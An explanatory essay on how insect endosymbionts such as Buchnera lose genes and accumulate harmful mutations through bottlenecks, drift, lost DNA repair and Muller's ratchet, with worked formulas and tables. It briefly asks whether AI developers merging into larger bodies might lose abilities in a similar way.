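# Gene loss and dependence in bacteria that live inside host cells, and what they suggest about merging AI developers

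## What changes when a bacterium moves into a host cell for good?

An endosymbiont is an organism that lives inside the cells or body of another organism, the host. Many endosymbionts are bacteria. *Endosymbiosis* (Wernegreen, 2004) estimates that about 10 to 15 percent of insects get essential nutrients from bacteria that live inside them, and that these partnerships have lasted for tens to hundreds of millions of years. The bacteria pass from mother to offspring and never return to life outside the host. Over that time they have lost most of their ancestors' genes, accumulated harmful mutations and become unable to live alone. The standard example is *Buchnera aphidicola*, which lives in aphids, small insects that suck sap from plants.

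### The aphid and *Buchnera*

Animals build their proteins from about twenty amino acids. They can make some of these, but they have to get the others, the essential amino acids, from food. Aphids drink phloem sap, which is rich in sugar but contains very little of the essential amino acids, and *Buchnera* makes these for them.

In *Trading amino acids at the aphid–Buchnera symbiotic interface*, Feng, Edwards and colleagues (2019) worked out part of the exchange between the pea aphid and its bacterium, *Buchnera*. The bacteria live in specialised aphid cells called bacteriocytes. Each bacteriocyte holds thousands of bacteria, and the aphid wraps each one in its own membrane. Glutamine, a non-essential amino acid, enters the bacteriocyte from the aphid's body fluid, and enzymes there turn much of it into glutamate and then into other non-essential amino acids. These must cross the membrane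 to reach the bacteria, and Feng's team identified a membrane protein that carries five small ones (proline, alanine, serine, cysteine and glycine). *Buchnera* uses what it receives to build essential amino acids, which cross back to the aphid. For some amino acids, the aphid's genome encodes certain steps of the pathway and the bacterium's genome encodes the rest, so neither could make them alone.

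A young aphid inherits its *Buchnera* bacteria from its mother, a process called vertical transmission. For most of the aphid life cycle, females reproduce without mating and embryos develop inside them. Braendle, Miura and colleagues (2003), in *Developmental Origin and Evolution of Bacteriocytes in the Aphid–Buchnera Symbiosis*, describe how the mother's bacteria enter each embryo through an opening at its rear end. In the sexual phase, the bacteria enter the egg instead. *Buchnera* reached aphids between 160 and 280 million years ago, according to *Mom Knows Best*, a review of how mothers pass on microbes, and the two have evolved together ever since.

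*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, is a free-living relative of *Buchnera* and gives some idea of what *Buchnera*'s ancestor could do. It grows in a gut, in water, or in a laboratory flask of sugar and mineral salts, from which it makes every amino acid it needs. It switches genes on and off as its food and temperature change. *Buchnera*, by contrast, lacks most of the pathways for non-essential amino acids, and Wernegreen notes that bacteria of this kind have lost most of their regulatory functions and respond poorly to changes around them. Researchers cannot easily grow these bacteria outside their insect hosts, so they have learned most of what they know from genomes. The fourteen genomes in *Comprehensive Analysis of the Fourteen Complete Genome Sequences of Buchnera aphidicola* each have between 553 and 585 protein-coding genes, while *E. coli* has more than 4,000.

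*Buchnera* has lost the ability to make many amino acids that it needs itself, but it has kept the pathways for those its host needs. This pattern makes sense only if the aphid's success has shaped the bacterium's genome, as discussed below.

### Small numbers, no exchange, a generous host

When the ancestors of *Buchnera* settled inside aphids, their populations became small and began to pass through repeated bottlenecks. They also stopped exchanging DNA with other bacteria and came to live in a stable environment where the host met many of their needs.

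A bottleneck is a sharp fall in population size. *Direct flow cytometry measurements reveal a fine-tuning of symbiotic cell dynamics* reports that an aphid's *Buchnera* population grows about 460-fold as the insect develops, from 26,000 in a late embryo to 12 million in a young adult. The population then falls sharply again because each egg receives only about 1,800 bacteria in the pea aphid, and from 850 to more than 8,000 in other aphid species.

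Chance largely determines which bacteria get into the egg. If an unusual number of them have a slightly faulty gene, that gene becomes more common in the daughter than in the mother, even though it has no benefit. This chance change in gene frequencies is called genetic drift. Purifying selection works against drift by removing harmful mutations. For example, a mutation that stops a bacterium from copying its DNA disappears because that bacterium leaves no descendants.

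How the two forces balance depends on the effective population size, or *N*e, which is the size of an idealised population in which chance would change gene frequencies as fast as it does in the real one. It can be far smaller than the actual number of individuals. *The Evolution of Bacterial Genome Architecture* (Bobay and Ochman, 2017) gives an estimate of about one million for *Buchnera*, although a single young adult aphid holds roughly twelve times that many bacteria. Comparable estimates for most bacterial species run from one million to one billion, which puts *Buchnera* at the very bottom of the range. These estimates are imprecise because they depend on mutation rates, and nobody had measured the rate for *Buchnera* directly.

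In organisms with a single copy of their genome, such as bacteria, a mutation's fate depends on 2 × *N*e × *s*, where *N*e is the effective population size and *s* is the fraction by which the mutation raises or lowers its carrier's reproduction. When this product is far below 1, drift determines whether the mutation spreads; when it is far above 1, selection does. For a mutation that lowers reproduction by one part in ten million, the product is 200 in an effective population of one billion, and selection removes the mutation. In an effective population of one million, the product is 0.2, and the mutation may spread by chance to every member. Selection removes lethal mutations from both populations, so the smaller one is especially exposed only to mild damage, which can accumulate for a very long time.

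Free-living bacteria can repair some genetic damage through recombination, the exchange of DNA between genomes. A bacterium with a damaged gene can acquire an intact copy from another strain, so two genomes with different faults can produce one with neither. *Buchnera* can almost never do this. The bacteria around it are close relatives with much the same faults, and it rarely if ever meets a different strain. Wernegreen reports that it also lacks the genes and mobile DNA that usually bring new genes in. Once such a lineage loses its last undamaged genome, nothing can rebuild it. Biologists call the stepwise decline that follows Muller's ratchet.

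Living inside a cell does not have this effect on its own. *Wolbachia*, another bacterium that lives in insect cells, sometimes moves between hosts and encounters other strains. Its genome has high levels of recombination and a lot of repetitive and mobile DNA.

The last change is that the bacterium needs fewer genes. A free-living bacterium needs genes for finding food, coping with drought or heat, and making whatever its surroundings don't provide. Inside a bacteriocyte, the host supplies much of this, and the supply hardly varies. Bobay and Ochman point out that such surroundings make many once-useful genes redundant. Selection then stops preserving these genes, and mutations disable and eventually delete them. This shrinking of the genome is called genome reduction.

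The rule above distinguishes these causes. Bottlenecks lower *N*e, so the lineage may lose a gene even though it is still useful. When the host supplies what a gene used to provide, *s* falls because the gene is no longer useful, and losing it does no harm as long as the host keeps up the supply. Genome sequences alone do not always show which of the two happened, since the gene is missing either way.

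### Selection at two levels

*Buchnera* evolves under selection at two levels, among the bacteria inside one aphid and among aphids. Suppose a mutation stops one bacterium from making tryptophan, an essential amino acid, and the energy this frees lets it divide faster. Its descendants take over inside that aphid, but the aphid is then short of tryptophan and leaves fewer daughters to carry the bacteria.

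Vertical transmission links the two levels of selection. A bacterium that can reach the next generation only through its host's eggs depends on that host surviving and breeding, and Hurst (2017), in *Extended genomes*, argues that selection among hosts is probably the stronger of the two for inherited microbes. The link is incomplete because bacteria that pass only through mothers gain nothing from sons, and some of them, including *Wolbachia*, kill male offspring or turn them into females.

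Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, are less confident that the two partners' interests align. In their mathematical model of partners that cannot live apart, each step that makes the endosymbiont more helpful multiplies the host's fitness by *e*^α and the endosymbiont's own fitness by *e*^−β, where α and β measure how strongly selection acts on each side. Only β matters when bacteria compete inside one host, because they all gain or suffer equally from the host's condition, but α matters when selection acts among hosts.

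In simulations with 100 to 10,000 endosymbionts per host and between a thousand and ten million hosts, the relationship usually evolved towards exploitation of the host, especially where each host held many endosymbionts or where endosymbionts could move between hosts. Strict vertical transmission could align the interests of host and endosymbiont, but only if the host population was above a critical size. These results are theoretical and come from a simplified model in which each host holds only one type of endosymbiont at a time. They don't show that *Buchnera* exploits aphids, but they are a reason not to assume that such partnerships are harmonious.

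The bottleneck also has a second effect in the model. When a host carries few bacteria, drift outweighs selection among them, so a variant that multiplies at the host's expense is less likely to take over. *Changes in Endosymbiont Complexity Drive Host-Level Compensatory Adaptations in Cicadas* gives this as a reason why hosts benefit from passing on few bacteria. The bottleneck that lets mild damage build up in *Buchnera* therefore also protects the aphid from being overrun. An aphid lineage that passed on many more bacteria would reduce the buildup of damage but increase the risk that a harmful variant takes over.

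### Partners that can leave and partners that cannot

A partnership is facultative for an organism that can survive and reproduce without its partner, and obligate for one that cannot. The bacteria that live in the roots of peas and beans and supply them with nitrogen are facultative partners, since they can also live in soil. So is *Vibrio fischeri*, a glowing bacterium that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid and helps camouflage the squid. The squid expels about 90 percent of its *Vibrio* into the sea every day, and young squid pick up theirs from the water.

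According to *Insect-bacteria parallel evolution in multiple-co-obligate-aphid association*, nearly all aphid species need *Buchnera*, while other bacteria, such as *Hamiltonella defensa*, occur in only some aphids. *Hamiltonella* can protect an aphid against parasitic wasps, which helps a lot where wasps are common, but an aphid without it can still grow and breed.

The label applies to each partner separately, and one may depend on the other without being needed in return. The pea aphid and *Buchnera* need each other to survive and reproduce.

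### When two organisms become one

Mitochondria release most of the usable energy in the cells of animals, plants and fungi. They descend from a bacterium that another single-celled organism took in well over a billion years ago, and they still have a little DNA of their own. How the partnership began is uncertain. Lynch and colleagues say the ancestor may have been a parasite, partly because its relatives include bacteria that live inside cells and cause disease. The two became inseparable once the host relied on the mitochondrion for energy and many of the mitochondrion's genes had moved into the host's nucleus.

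Biologists count this merger among the major evolutionary transitions, in which independent units combine into a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) argue in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* that a small number of these transitions drove the evolution of life on Earth. In others, single cells became multicellular bodies, and solitary insects became colonies in which most members never breed. After such a transition, natural selection acts mainly on the larger unit, and its parts no longer reproduce independently.

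*A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (Wilmsen and Kost, 2026) proposes two separate criteria for whether a partnership has got that far: whether the partners work as a single body, and whether they pass to the next generation together. The squid and its *Vibrio* do neither. Some hosts and microbes need each other to function but find new partners in each generation, so they remain separate lineages. The pea aphid and *Buchnera* meet both criteria, and Wilmsen and Kost class them as a completed transition. The main evidence for joint inheritance is that the aphids' family tree matches their bacteria's branch for branch, as one would expect if the bacteria had never changed hosts.

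A completed transition need not benefit either partner. Lynch and colleagues stress that partners can become unable to separate even when one or both do no better, or do worse, than before they met.

In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) note in passing that the lower-level units in major transitions tend to become simpler over time. Mitochondria come to depend on the genes of the nucleus, for instance, and the specialised castes of social insects have smaller brains. They were writing about how groups of interacting AI agents might keep learning new things, not about companies. But AI developers, the organisations that train advanced AI models, could also become parts of something larger, such as a consortium, through which separate organisations pool resources or follow common rules, or a national project that a state directs,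 owns or largely supplies. Would they lose abilities in a similar way, and could they still work alone if the larger body failed?

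## How do resident bacteria lose their genes?

A bacterium that lives permanently inside host cells loses genes both one at a time and in long stretches, and it almost never gets them back. The free-living ancestor of *Buchnera* probably had about 2,400 genes, roughly four times as many as *Buchnera* has today. Most of the loss seems to have happened early in the partnership. Biologists still disagree about how much of the loss was bad luck and how much helped the bacteria grow.

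### From useful gene to missing gene

The *Buchnera* of one aphid species, *Uroleucon ambrosiae*, has lost its genes for making ornithine, a compound that cells turn into the amino acid arginine. *Sequence Conservation and Functional Constraint on Intergenic Spacers in Reduced Genomes*, a comparison of *Buchnera* genomes, suggests this happened because the aphid may get plenty of arginine from its food. Arginine makes up 25 percent of the free amino acids in the sap of one plant it feeds on.

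If that is right, the loss would have gone roughly as follows. While arginine was scarce, an aphid whose bacteria could not make ornithine grew badly and left few daughters. Once the sap supplied arginine, a mutation that broke one of the ornithine genes harmed neither partner. With *s* now close to zero, drift could spread the broken copy through repeated bottlenecks until every bacterium in one line of aphids carried it. That line could then replace others, also by chance.

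The broken gene was still there at this point, as a remnant that biologists call a pseudogene. Pseudogenes shrink because mutations in bacteria remove DNA more often than they add it, a pattern called deletion bias. A bacterium that loses part of a working gene usually leaves fewer descendants, so selection preserves working genes but not pseudogenes. *Reductive Evolution in Bacteria* (Wixon, 2001) describes a gene, *metK*, partway through this process in *Rickettsia*, the group that includes the typhus bacterium. The gene had mutations, mostly deletions, in six of eight species, while its neighbours had none. In *Buchnera*, the last traces of a pseudogene can take 40 to 60 million years to disappear, according to an estimate cited in *Tempo and mode of early gene loss in endosymbiotic bacteria from insects* (Delmotte, Rispe and colleagues, 2006).

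If a gene has a single wrong letter, another mutation can correct it. Once the gene has several faults or is missing a part, mutations have a negligible chance of rebuilding it, and the bacterium needs a working copy from elsewhere. *Buchnera* and similar bacteria cannot take up foreign DNA, so they cannot replace the genes they lose this way, which Delmotte and colleagues call a "one-way ticket to genome shrinkage".

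Genes can become unnecessary for reasons other than food. The aphid has its own enzyme that may do a similar job to the missing ornithine genes. The same *Buchnera* has also lost its genes for making pantothenate, a B vitamin, possibly because *Hamiltonella*, the second bacterium in these aphids, now supplies it.

### Large deletions or many small ones?

Moran and Mira (2001), in *The process of genome shrinkage in the obligate symbiont Buchnera aphidicola*, reconstructed the genes of *Buchnera*'s ancestor by comparing *Buchnera* with *E. coli* and other relatives. If a gene occurs in several branches of the family, their common ancestor probably had it. The reconstructed ancestor had 2,425 genes, and the *Buchnera* genome they used had 564.

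Moran and Mira then lined up *Buchnera*'s genome with its ancestor's. *Buchnera*'s genes fell into 153 blocks of 1 to 34 genes, each in the same order as in the ancestor. *Buchnera* had lost 503 genes from inside these blocks and 1,403 from the gaps between them, probably as the genome broke and rejoined. Some of the missing stretches were long and had contained neighbouring genes with unrelated functions. Moran and Mira concluded that large deletions had probably removed many genes at once, soon after the bacteria became dependent on aphids. A mildly useful gene could then have disappeared because it sat among useless ones, and *Buchnera*'s present set of genes would depend partly on where the first deletions happened to fall.

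A gap of forty genes looks much the same today whether one deletion made it or forty did. Delmotte and colleagues compared three *Buchnera* genomes with those of endosymbionts from a tsetse fly and a carpenter ant, and found that most early losses had come in fairly small blocks. They assumed that all five bacteria descended from a single ancestor that had already lost many genes, which they call a working hypothesis. Other researchers have found evidence that the ant and tsetse bacteria became endosymbionts separately from *Buchnera*. If so, some of the small losses that appear to be shared happened separately in different lineages.

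Large deletions are possible, and they can happen fast. The review *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* (Martínez-Cano, Reyes-Prieto and colleagues, 2015) reports that the bacterium of the rice weevil lost about 55 percent of its genes in 28,000 years. Its genome still contains 1,771 pseudogenes, and about 18 percent of the genome consists of insertion sequences, which are short pieces of DNA that copy themselves around the genome. When two identical copies point the same way, the cell can mistakenly join one to the other and lose everything between them. An endosymbiont full of such repeats therefore has many places where a large deletion can start. I would not expect the same speed in a lineage without them, but the symbiotic strain of *Polynucleobacter necessarius*, a bacterium that lives in a single-celled organism, has also lost more than 40 percent of its coding capacity without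 any burst of insertion sequences.

### Which genes go first, and which go together

Some genes were more likely to be lost than others. Delmotte and colleagues ranked genes by a feature of their sequence in *E. coli* that indicates how strongly selection has adapted them for heavy use. Early on, the endosymbionts' ancestor lost 123 of the 158 genes with the weakest adaptation, but only 22 of the 166 with the strongest. Genes whose proteins change little between free-living species also tended to survive. So even if the losses spread by drift, selection still helped preserve the most important genes.

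Losing one gene can also lead to the loss of others. If a pathway needs four enzymes and a mutation destroys the gene for one, the other three may no longer be useful, and selection stops preserving their genes too. Biologists call this the domino theory. For example, the *Buchnera* of the aphid *Cinara tujafilina* has lost *pgi*, a gene that links two routes for processing sugar, and it also lacks two genes from one of those routes.

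Martínez-Cano, Bor and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the Domino Theory of Gene Loss in Buchnera aphidicola*, looked for this pattern in 18 *Buchnera* genomes. They examined 85 gene families that some genomes had lost and others had kept, and found 43 pairs that tended to disappear together. None of the genes involved sat next to each other, so single deletions do not explain the pairs.

They then asked whether the same pairs interact in *E. coli*, where other researchers had deleted genes singly and in twos. If a bacterium grows at a fraction ω₁ of the normal rate without one gene and ω₂ without the other, and the two genes are independent, it should grow at ω₁ × ω₂ without both. The interaction is the difference between the observed and the expected value:

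ε = ω₁₂ − ω₁ω₂

Suppose each deletion alone cuts growth to 0.9. The expected growth with both deletions is then 0.81. If the double mutant still grows at 0.9, ε is +0.09 and the second loss does not slow growth further, as the domino theory requires. If it grows at only 0.3, ε is −0.51 and each gene was compensating for the loss of the other. Genes that *Buchnera* lost together tended to have positive interactions in *E. coli*, while other pairs tended to have negative ones. This pattern appeared when *E. coli* grew on a minimal diet but not on a rich one. The rich diet might seem closer to conditions inside a host cell, which supplies many nutrients, so these results support the theory only modestly.

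### Losing the means of repair

Some of the missing genes had protected the others by helping to repair DNA. Wixon reports that *Buchnera* has no *recA* gene but has kept the *recBCD* genes, which is unusual because their products normally work together. When both strands of a DNA molecule break, the RecBCD enzyme trims the broken ends. RecA then finds the matching stretch in an intact copy of the genome and pairs the two, so that the cell can restore what is missing. *Buchnera* can still trim the ends but lacks the usual means of completing the repair. It also has incomplete sets of genes for excision repair, which cuts out damaged stretches of DNA, and for the SOS system, which cells switch on when damage is heavy.

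Most of the repair genes that *Buchnera* lost were in the gaps between Moran and Mira's blocks, so they may have disappeared early, in large deletions that also removed neighbouring genes.

A bacterium that repairs its DNA badly acquires more mutations, and more of its genes break. This can eliminate a gene of small value from the whole population. Martínez-Cano and colleagues' 2015 review gives a simple model in which μ is the rate at which mutation disables a gene and *s* is the fraction by which losing the gene reduces fitness. In a very large population, the share of bacteria that still have the working gene settles at 1 − μ/*s* if μ is smaller than *s*, and at zero if μ is larger. If losing a gene reduces fitness by one part in a million and mutation disables it in one bacterium in ten million per generation, 90 percent of the population keeps it. If the loss of a repair gene then makes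 mutation twenty times as frequent, μ exceeds *s* and the working gene disappears, even without genetic drift.

The best evidence on repair genes comes from bacteria in lice that eat dove feathers. Boyd, James and colleagues (2024), in *Stochasticity, determinism, and contingency shape genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria*, compared 34 lineages of *Sodalis* bacteria whose closely related ancestors had nearly the same genes and moved into these lice independently. Free-living bacteria have two repair genes for each of several kinds of DNA damage, and the louse bacteria had often lost one of the two. All but two of the endosymbionts lacked either *mutM* or *mutY*, which guard against the same type of error, but none lacked both. In other bacteria, losing both raises the mutation rate 25 to 75 times as much as losing one. The louse bacteria could apparently tolerate losing either gene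 but not both, so the first loss left them without a backup and made the remaining gene indispensable, which is the reverse of the domino effect.

Boyd and colleagues also found that endosymbionts with fewer genes for repair, recombination and replication had diverged further from their free-living relative (R² = 0.79). They suggest that losing repair genes sped up the endosymbionts' evolution. The causation could partly run the other way, since a lineage that mutates quickly for some other reason will also lose repair genes sooner. A small genome may also need less careful repair, because fewer genes are at risk each time it is copied.

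A genome with poor DNA repair does not necessarily keep shrinking. Some bacteria that live in marine animals have lost the repair genes *recA* or *mutY* but still have fairly large genomes, according to *Horizontal transmission and recombination maintain forever young bacterial symbiont genomes*. These bacteria move between hosts more often than insect endosymbionts do, which may let them exchange genes.

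### Long stability

After its early losses, *Buchnera* changed very slowly. *50 million years of genomic stasis in endosymbiotic bacteria* (Tamas, Klasson and colleagues, 2002) compared the *Buchnera* of two aphid species and found no rearrangements and no new genes in 50 to 70 million years. Gene content and order changed more than 2,000 times as fast in *E. coli* and its free-living relatives. But individual *Buchnera* genes continued to break and disappear, and Delmotte and colleagues estimated the rate at one every two to three million years.

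A larger study, *Comparative genomics of the primary endosymbiont Buchnera aphidicola in aphid hosts*, compares 72 *Buchnera* genomes and again finds very few rearrangements. Only 256 of the 684 genes found across these genomes occur in all of them, so gene order has changed less than gene content. The study also reports some gene "gains", but these are relative to other groups of *Buchnera* rather than to the ancestor, so a gene that one group kept and the others lost would count as a gain.

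Old endosymbionts have lost their insertion sequences, and with them many of the places where large deletions start. This is a likelier reason for the stability than the missing *recA*. Biologists first suspected *recA* because RecA helps to rearrange DNA, but several other endosymbionts have the gene and equally stable genomes, while *Portiera*, which lives in whiteflies, lacks it and has rearranged its genome anyway. Almost every gene that old endosymbionts still have is also necessary by now, so a large deletion would nearly always kill the bacterium or starve its host.

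### When the losses start again

Planthoppers, another group of sap-feeding insects, show what can end such a period of stability. Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, sequenced DNA from 149 planthopper species and compared 131 complete genomes of two endosymbionts, *Sulcia* and *Vidania*. Both have lived in planthoppers for about 263 million years. In the common ancestor of today's planthoppers, *Sulcia* helped make three essential amino acids and *Vidania* made seven. Each had fewer than 200 identified genes.

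The comparison showed no gene gains in either *Sulcia* or *Vidania*. Some genomes had lost less than 5 percent of the ancestral genes. But *Vidania* had lost 25 to 49 genes on each of five branches of the family tree, and in four of those five cases *Sulcia* had disappeared.

Gene loss has gone furthest in the *Vidania* of a planthopper in the genus *Saccharosydne*. Its genome has 50,141 base pairs (the letters of DNA), the fewest known in any bacterium, leaving aside mitochondria and chloroplasts. The genome of the *Vidania* in *Malenia bosnica*, a distantly related planthopper, shrank independently to 52,460 base pairs and kept almost the same genes. Both can still make one amino acid, phenylalanine, which insects use to harden and darken their outer covering. Neither has any of the enzymes that attach amino acids to the molecules that carry them into new proteins, so the host probably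 supplies those enzymes.

*Saccharosydne* also carries a newer bacterium, *Tokpelaia*. Ma, Michalik and colleagues (2025) found in *Contrasting Genomic Trajectories of Bartonellaceae Symbionts of Planthoppers* that it has complete pathways for three essential amino acids that *Vidania* no longer makes, and parts of the pathways for three that *Sulcia* used to make. When a newcomer makes the same nutrients as an older partner, selection no longer keeps the older partner's genes for them intact. Diet may have removed this selection in other planthoppers. The young of *Malenia bosnica* and its relatives eat fungus instead of sap, and another planthopper whose *Vidania* has a much reduced genome lives in caves.

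Genomes from living insects give only approximate timing. They can place the gene losses and a newcomer's arrival on the same branch of the evolutionary tree without showing which came first, so the newcomer may have caused the losses or filled a gap that already existed. For many of the affected species, Michalik and colleagues found no other microbe with the missing genes, although their sequencing could have missed one.

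Something similar has happened to *Buchnera* at least once. In the aphid *Cinara cedri*, it has lost the ability to make tryptophan and lives alongside an abundant second bacterium, as Pérez-Brocal, Gil and colleagues (2006) report in *A small microbial genome*.

### How small can a genome be?

It would be natural to assume that *Buchnera* cannot live alone because it has too few genes. The sizes suggest otherwise.

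| Bacterium | Genome size (base pairs) | Can it grow alone? |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | about 4,500,000 | Yes |
| *Buchnera* of the pea aphid | 640,681 | No |
| Smallest engineered cell | 531,000 | Yes, in a rich medium |
| *Buchnera* of *Cinara cedri* | 422,434 | No |
| *Vidania* of *Saccharosydne* | 50,141 | No |

Researchers designed the engineered cell to keep the genes a bacterium needs when a laboratory supplies its nutrients. Its genome is smaller than that of the pea aphid's *Buchnera*, yet it grows alone and *Buchnera* does not, because the two have kept different genes. *Buchnera* has kept its genes for feeding the aphid, but Wixon notes that it has none for making phospholipids, the main material of its membranes, so it must depend on the aphid for them.

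### Drift, costly genes or too many mutations?

So far this section has explained gene loss mainly by drift. The host makes a gene useless, and chance and deletion bias then remove it. But selection could also remove a gene directly if using it harms the cell more than it helps, and a high mutation rate could destroy weakly useful genes in a population of any size. These causes are hard to tell apart in small host-bound populations, where all of them may act at once. Large free-living populations are more informative because drift is weak there.

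Some of those populations have small genomes too. *Pelagibacter*, one of the most common bacteria in the sea, has 1,354 protein-coding genes, and the typical gap between its genes is three letters long. It has no broken genes, whereas the weevil bacterium has 1,771. *Pelagibacter*'s genome looks like the result of streamlining, which is selection for a compact genome in water with few nutrients. So a genome can shrink without drift. But free-living bacteria seem to stop at around 1,300 genes, or perhaps 800 in one little-known marine group, while the *Vidania* of *Malenia bosnica* has 62 with known functions. The most extreme reductions occur only where a host provides much of what the bacterium needs.

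The Black Queen hypothesis describes how a free-living bacterium can gain by becoming dependent on others. *Prochlorococcus*, a photosynthetic marine bacterium, cannot break down hydrogen peroxide, a toxic chemical that sunlight produces in seawater. Other bacteria nearby do break it down, and because it passes freely through cells, they lower its level in the surrounding water too. *Prochlorococcus* therefore saves the resources it would need to make the enzyme itself. It benefits only while enough other bacteria keep making the enzyme, so the whole community cannot lose the gene. In an endosymbiosis, the host could be the helper, but the hypothesis applies only if losing the gene brings a benefit, whereas under drift the loss need only be harmless.

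*Prochlorococcus* also provides the main evidence that mutation contributes to gene loss. Some strains have lost repair genes and evolve quickly. Their proteins are no shorter than those of relatives with larger genomes, whereas one would expect shorter proteins if selection favoured economy throughout the genome. However, *Pelagibacter* has a small genome even though it has kept a repair gene that these strains lost. A raised mutation rate can speed gene loss, but genomes can evidently shrink without losing that gene.

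Laboratory experiments can test the explanations more directly, because researchers can delete genes from an otherwise unchanged bacterium and see what happens. In *Repeated, Selection-Driven Genome Reduction of Accessory Genes in Experimental Populations*, Lee and Marx (2012) grew 32 large populations of *Methylobacterium extorquens*, a bacterium found on leaves, for 1,500 generations. About 80 percent of the populations lost overlapping parts of one region, up to a tenth of the genome. In ten further lines, they cut the population to a single cell at every transfer, which makes drift as strong as possible. None of those lines had the same deletions.

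When Lee and Marx made such deletions in the original strain, it usually grew better, by up to 15 percent. The benefit came from losing particular genes, since two deletions of about the same length had quite different effects. But bacteria with the largest deletion were slower to switch from one food to another and less resistant to an antibiotic and to arsenate, a toxic compound. In a constant environment, the bacteria had benefited from losing abilities that would matter if conditions changed.

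Koskiniemi, Sun and colleagues (2012), in *Selection-Driven Gene Loss in Bacteria*, found something similar in *Salmonella*. Roughly a quarter of the 55 deletions they tested improved growth in at least one condition. One useful deletion in a later experiment disabled the flagellum, the rotating tail the bacterium swims with, which probably saved the energy needed to run it. Yet the same laboratory had earlier seen large deletions accumulate quickly under severe bottlenecks, where selection is weak. Lee and Marx's bottlenecked lines do not contradict this, because Lee and Marx checked them only for the deletions that had appeared in the large populations.

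The louse bacteria show how these forces combine in nature. The lice eat feathers, which are rich in amino acids but poor in B vitamins. All the bacterial lineages lost their pathways for making amino acids, and all kept genes for making the vitamins folate and biotin. So a gene's usefulness to the host predicted much of the outcome. Chance had more influence where two genes did similar work, and 887 genes survived in some lineages but not in others. *Copy-number changes in evolution* points out that bacteria may lose the same genes repeatedly either because the loss helps them or because selection no longer protects those genes, so the uniform loss of the amino acid genes does not show that losing them was an advantage.

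Researchers cannot run the decisive test on *Buchnera*, which would require growing it outside aphids and restoring a lost gene. Most plausibly, genes first fell out of use, and several forces then acted on them. Selection may have removed some genes that reduced fitness early on, while the population was still large. Drift probably became more important as the bottlenecks continued, and the loss of repair genes made further losses easier. The experiments on free-living bacteria bear mainly on that first stage.

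Bacteria can partly make up for lost genes by changing the ones they still have. Hitomi, Ishii and Ying (*Experimental evolution for the recovery of growth loss due to genome reduction*, 2024) started with an *E. coli* strain whose reduced genome made it grow much more slowly. After about 1,000 generations, it had regained a good part of its growth rate, with different mutations in different lines. None of the lines could regain the deleted genes, because no bacterium in the flask still had them.

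## Why do harmful mutations build up, and what slows them?

The genes that an endosymbiont keeps also deteriorate, as mildly harmful mutations accumulate in them through Muller's ratchet, a process the geneticist Hermann Muller described in 1964. Unless something slows it, the ratchet should eventually drive endosymbionts extinct. Yet *Buchnera* has lived in aphids for at least 160 million years, and *Sulcia* in planthoppers for about 263 million.

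### How the ratchet turns

We can sort the bacteria in a population into groups by how many harmful mutations each carries. Mutation constantly moves bacteria into worse groups but almost never moves one back, because a second mutation would have to exactly reverse the first. Selection counteracts this because bacteria with fewer harmful mutations leave slightly more descendants, so the best group keeps replacing the members it loses to mutation.

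If the best group is small, however, all its members may happen to die or acquire a harmful mutation in some generation. The best remaining bacteria then carry one harmful mutation each. Without recombination, the population cannot rebuild the genomes it has lost, and biologists say that the ratchet has clicked. Chance can then wipe out the group with one mutation too. As harmful mutations build up, the bacteria reproduce more slowly or die sooner. Allen, Light and colleagues (2009), in *Mutational Meltdown in Primary Endosymbionts*, call the expected end a mutational meltdown, in which the damage grows until the lineage dies out.

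In 1978 the mathematician John Haigh worked out how many individuals the best group should contain once mutation and selection are in balance:

*n*₀ = *N* × *e*^(−*U*/*s*)

Here *n*₀ is the expected number of least mutated individuals and *N* is the population size. *U* is the average number of new harmful mutations per genome in each generation, *s* is the fraction by which each mutation lowers its carrier's reproduction, and *e* is about 2.718. The formula assumes that all harmful mutations are equally bad and act independently.

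Each generation, mutation adds an average of *U* harmful mutations per individual, and selection removes a fraction *s* of those already there. The average number per individual settles at *U*/*s*, where the two amounts are equal. If the mutations are scattered at random among individuals, the share of individuals with none is *e*^(−*U*/*s*).

Suppose one bacterium in ten acquires a new harmful mutation each generation (*U* = 0.1) and each mutation lowers reproduction by 1 percent (*s* = 0.01). The average bacterium then carries ten mutations, and only about one in 22,000 carries none.

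| Population (*N*) | New mutations (*U*) | Cost of each (*s*) | Least mutated (*n*₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | about 0.45 |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 0.01 | about 454 |
| 10 million | 0.2 | 0.01 | about 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | about 3,679 |

When the expected number of mutation-free bacteria is 0.45, the population often has none, so the ratchet clicks quickly. A group of 454 can last much longer. But doubling the mutation rate reduces the expected number from 454 to nearly zero, even in a population of 10 million, so an endosymbiont that has lost repair genes may face a fast ratchet however large its population is.

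In the last row of the table, each mutation is ten times as harmful, and more than a third of the bacteria stay free of mutations even in the small population, because selection removes the damaged ones quickly. Mild mutations persist longer, so fewer bacteria are free of them.

### The chance that one mutation takes over

Haigh's formula gives the size of the best group, but not the chance that a particular mutation will spread to every member of the population, which biologists call fixation. For a new mutation in a haploid population, in which each individual has one copy of its genome, the probability is

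*P* = (1 − *e*^(−2*s*)) / (1 − *e*^(−2*Ns*))

In this formula *s* is negative for a harmful mutation and positive for a helpful one. A neutral mutation has a probability of 1/*N*, since every copy of the gene is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later copies.

In a population of 100, a mutation that lowers reproduction by 0.1 percent has about a 0.009 probability of fixation (spreading to every member), only slightly less than the 0.01 for a neutral mutation. In a population of 10,000, the probability is about 4 in a trillion. The larger population produces a hundred times as many such mutations, but each is about two billion times less likely to reach fixation.

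In an endosymbiont, *N* may be far smaller than the number of cells a host passes to its offspring. About 1,800 *Buchnera* cells enter each pea aphid egg, but many may be close relatives with identical genomes, which would make the effective number of founders much lower. *Ultra-accurate sequencing reveals an extreme transmission bottleneck in a deep-sea clam symbiosis* (Mirchandani, Pepper-Tunick and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which shifts in gene frequencies between aphid generations implied an effective population of only 10 to 20 genomes within a host.

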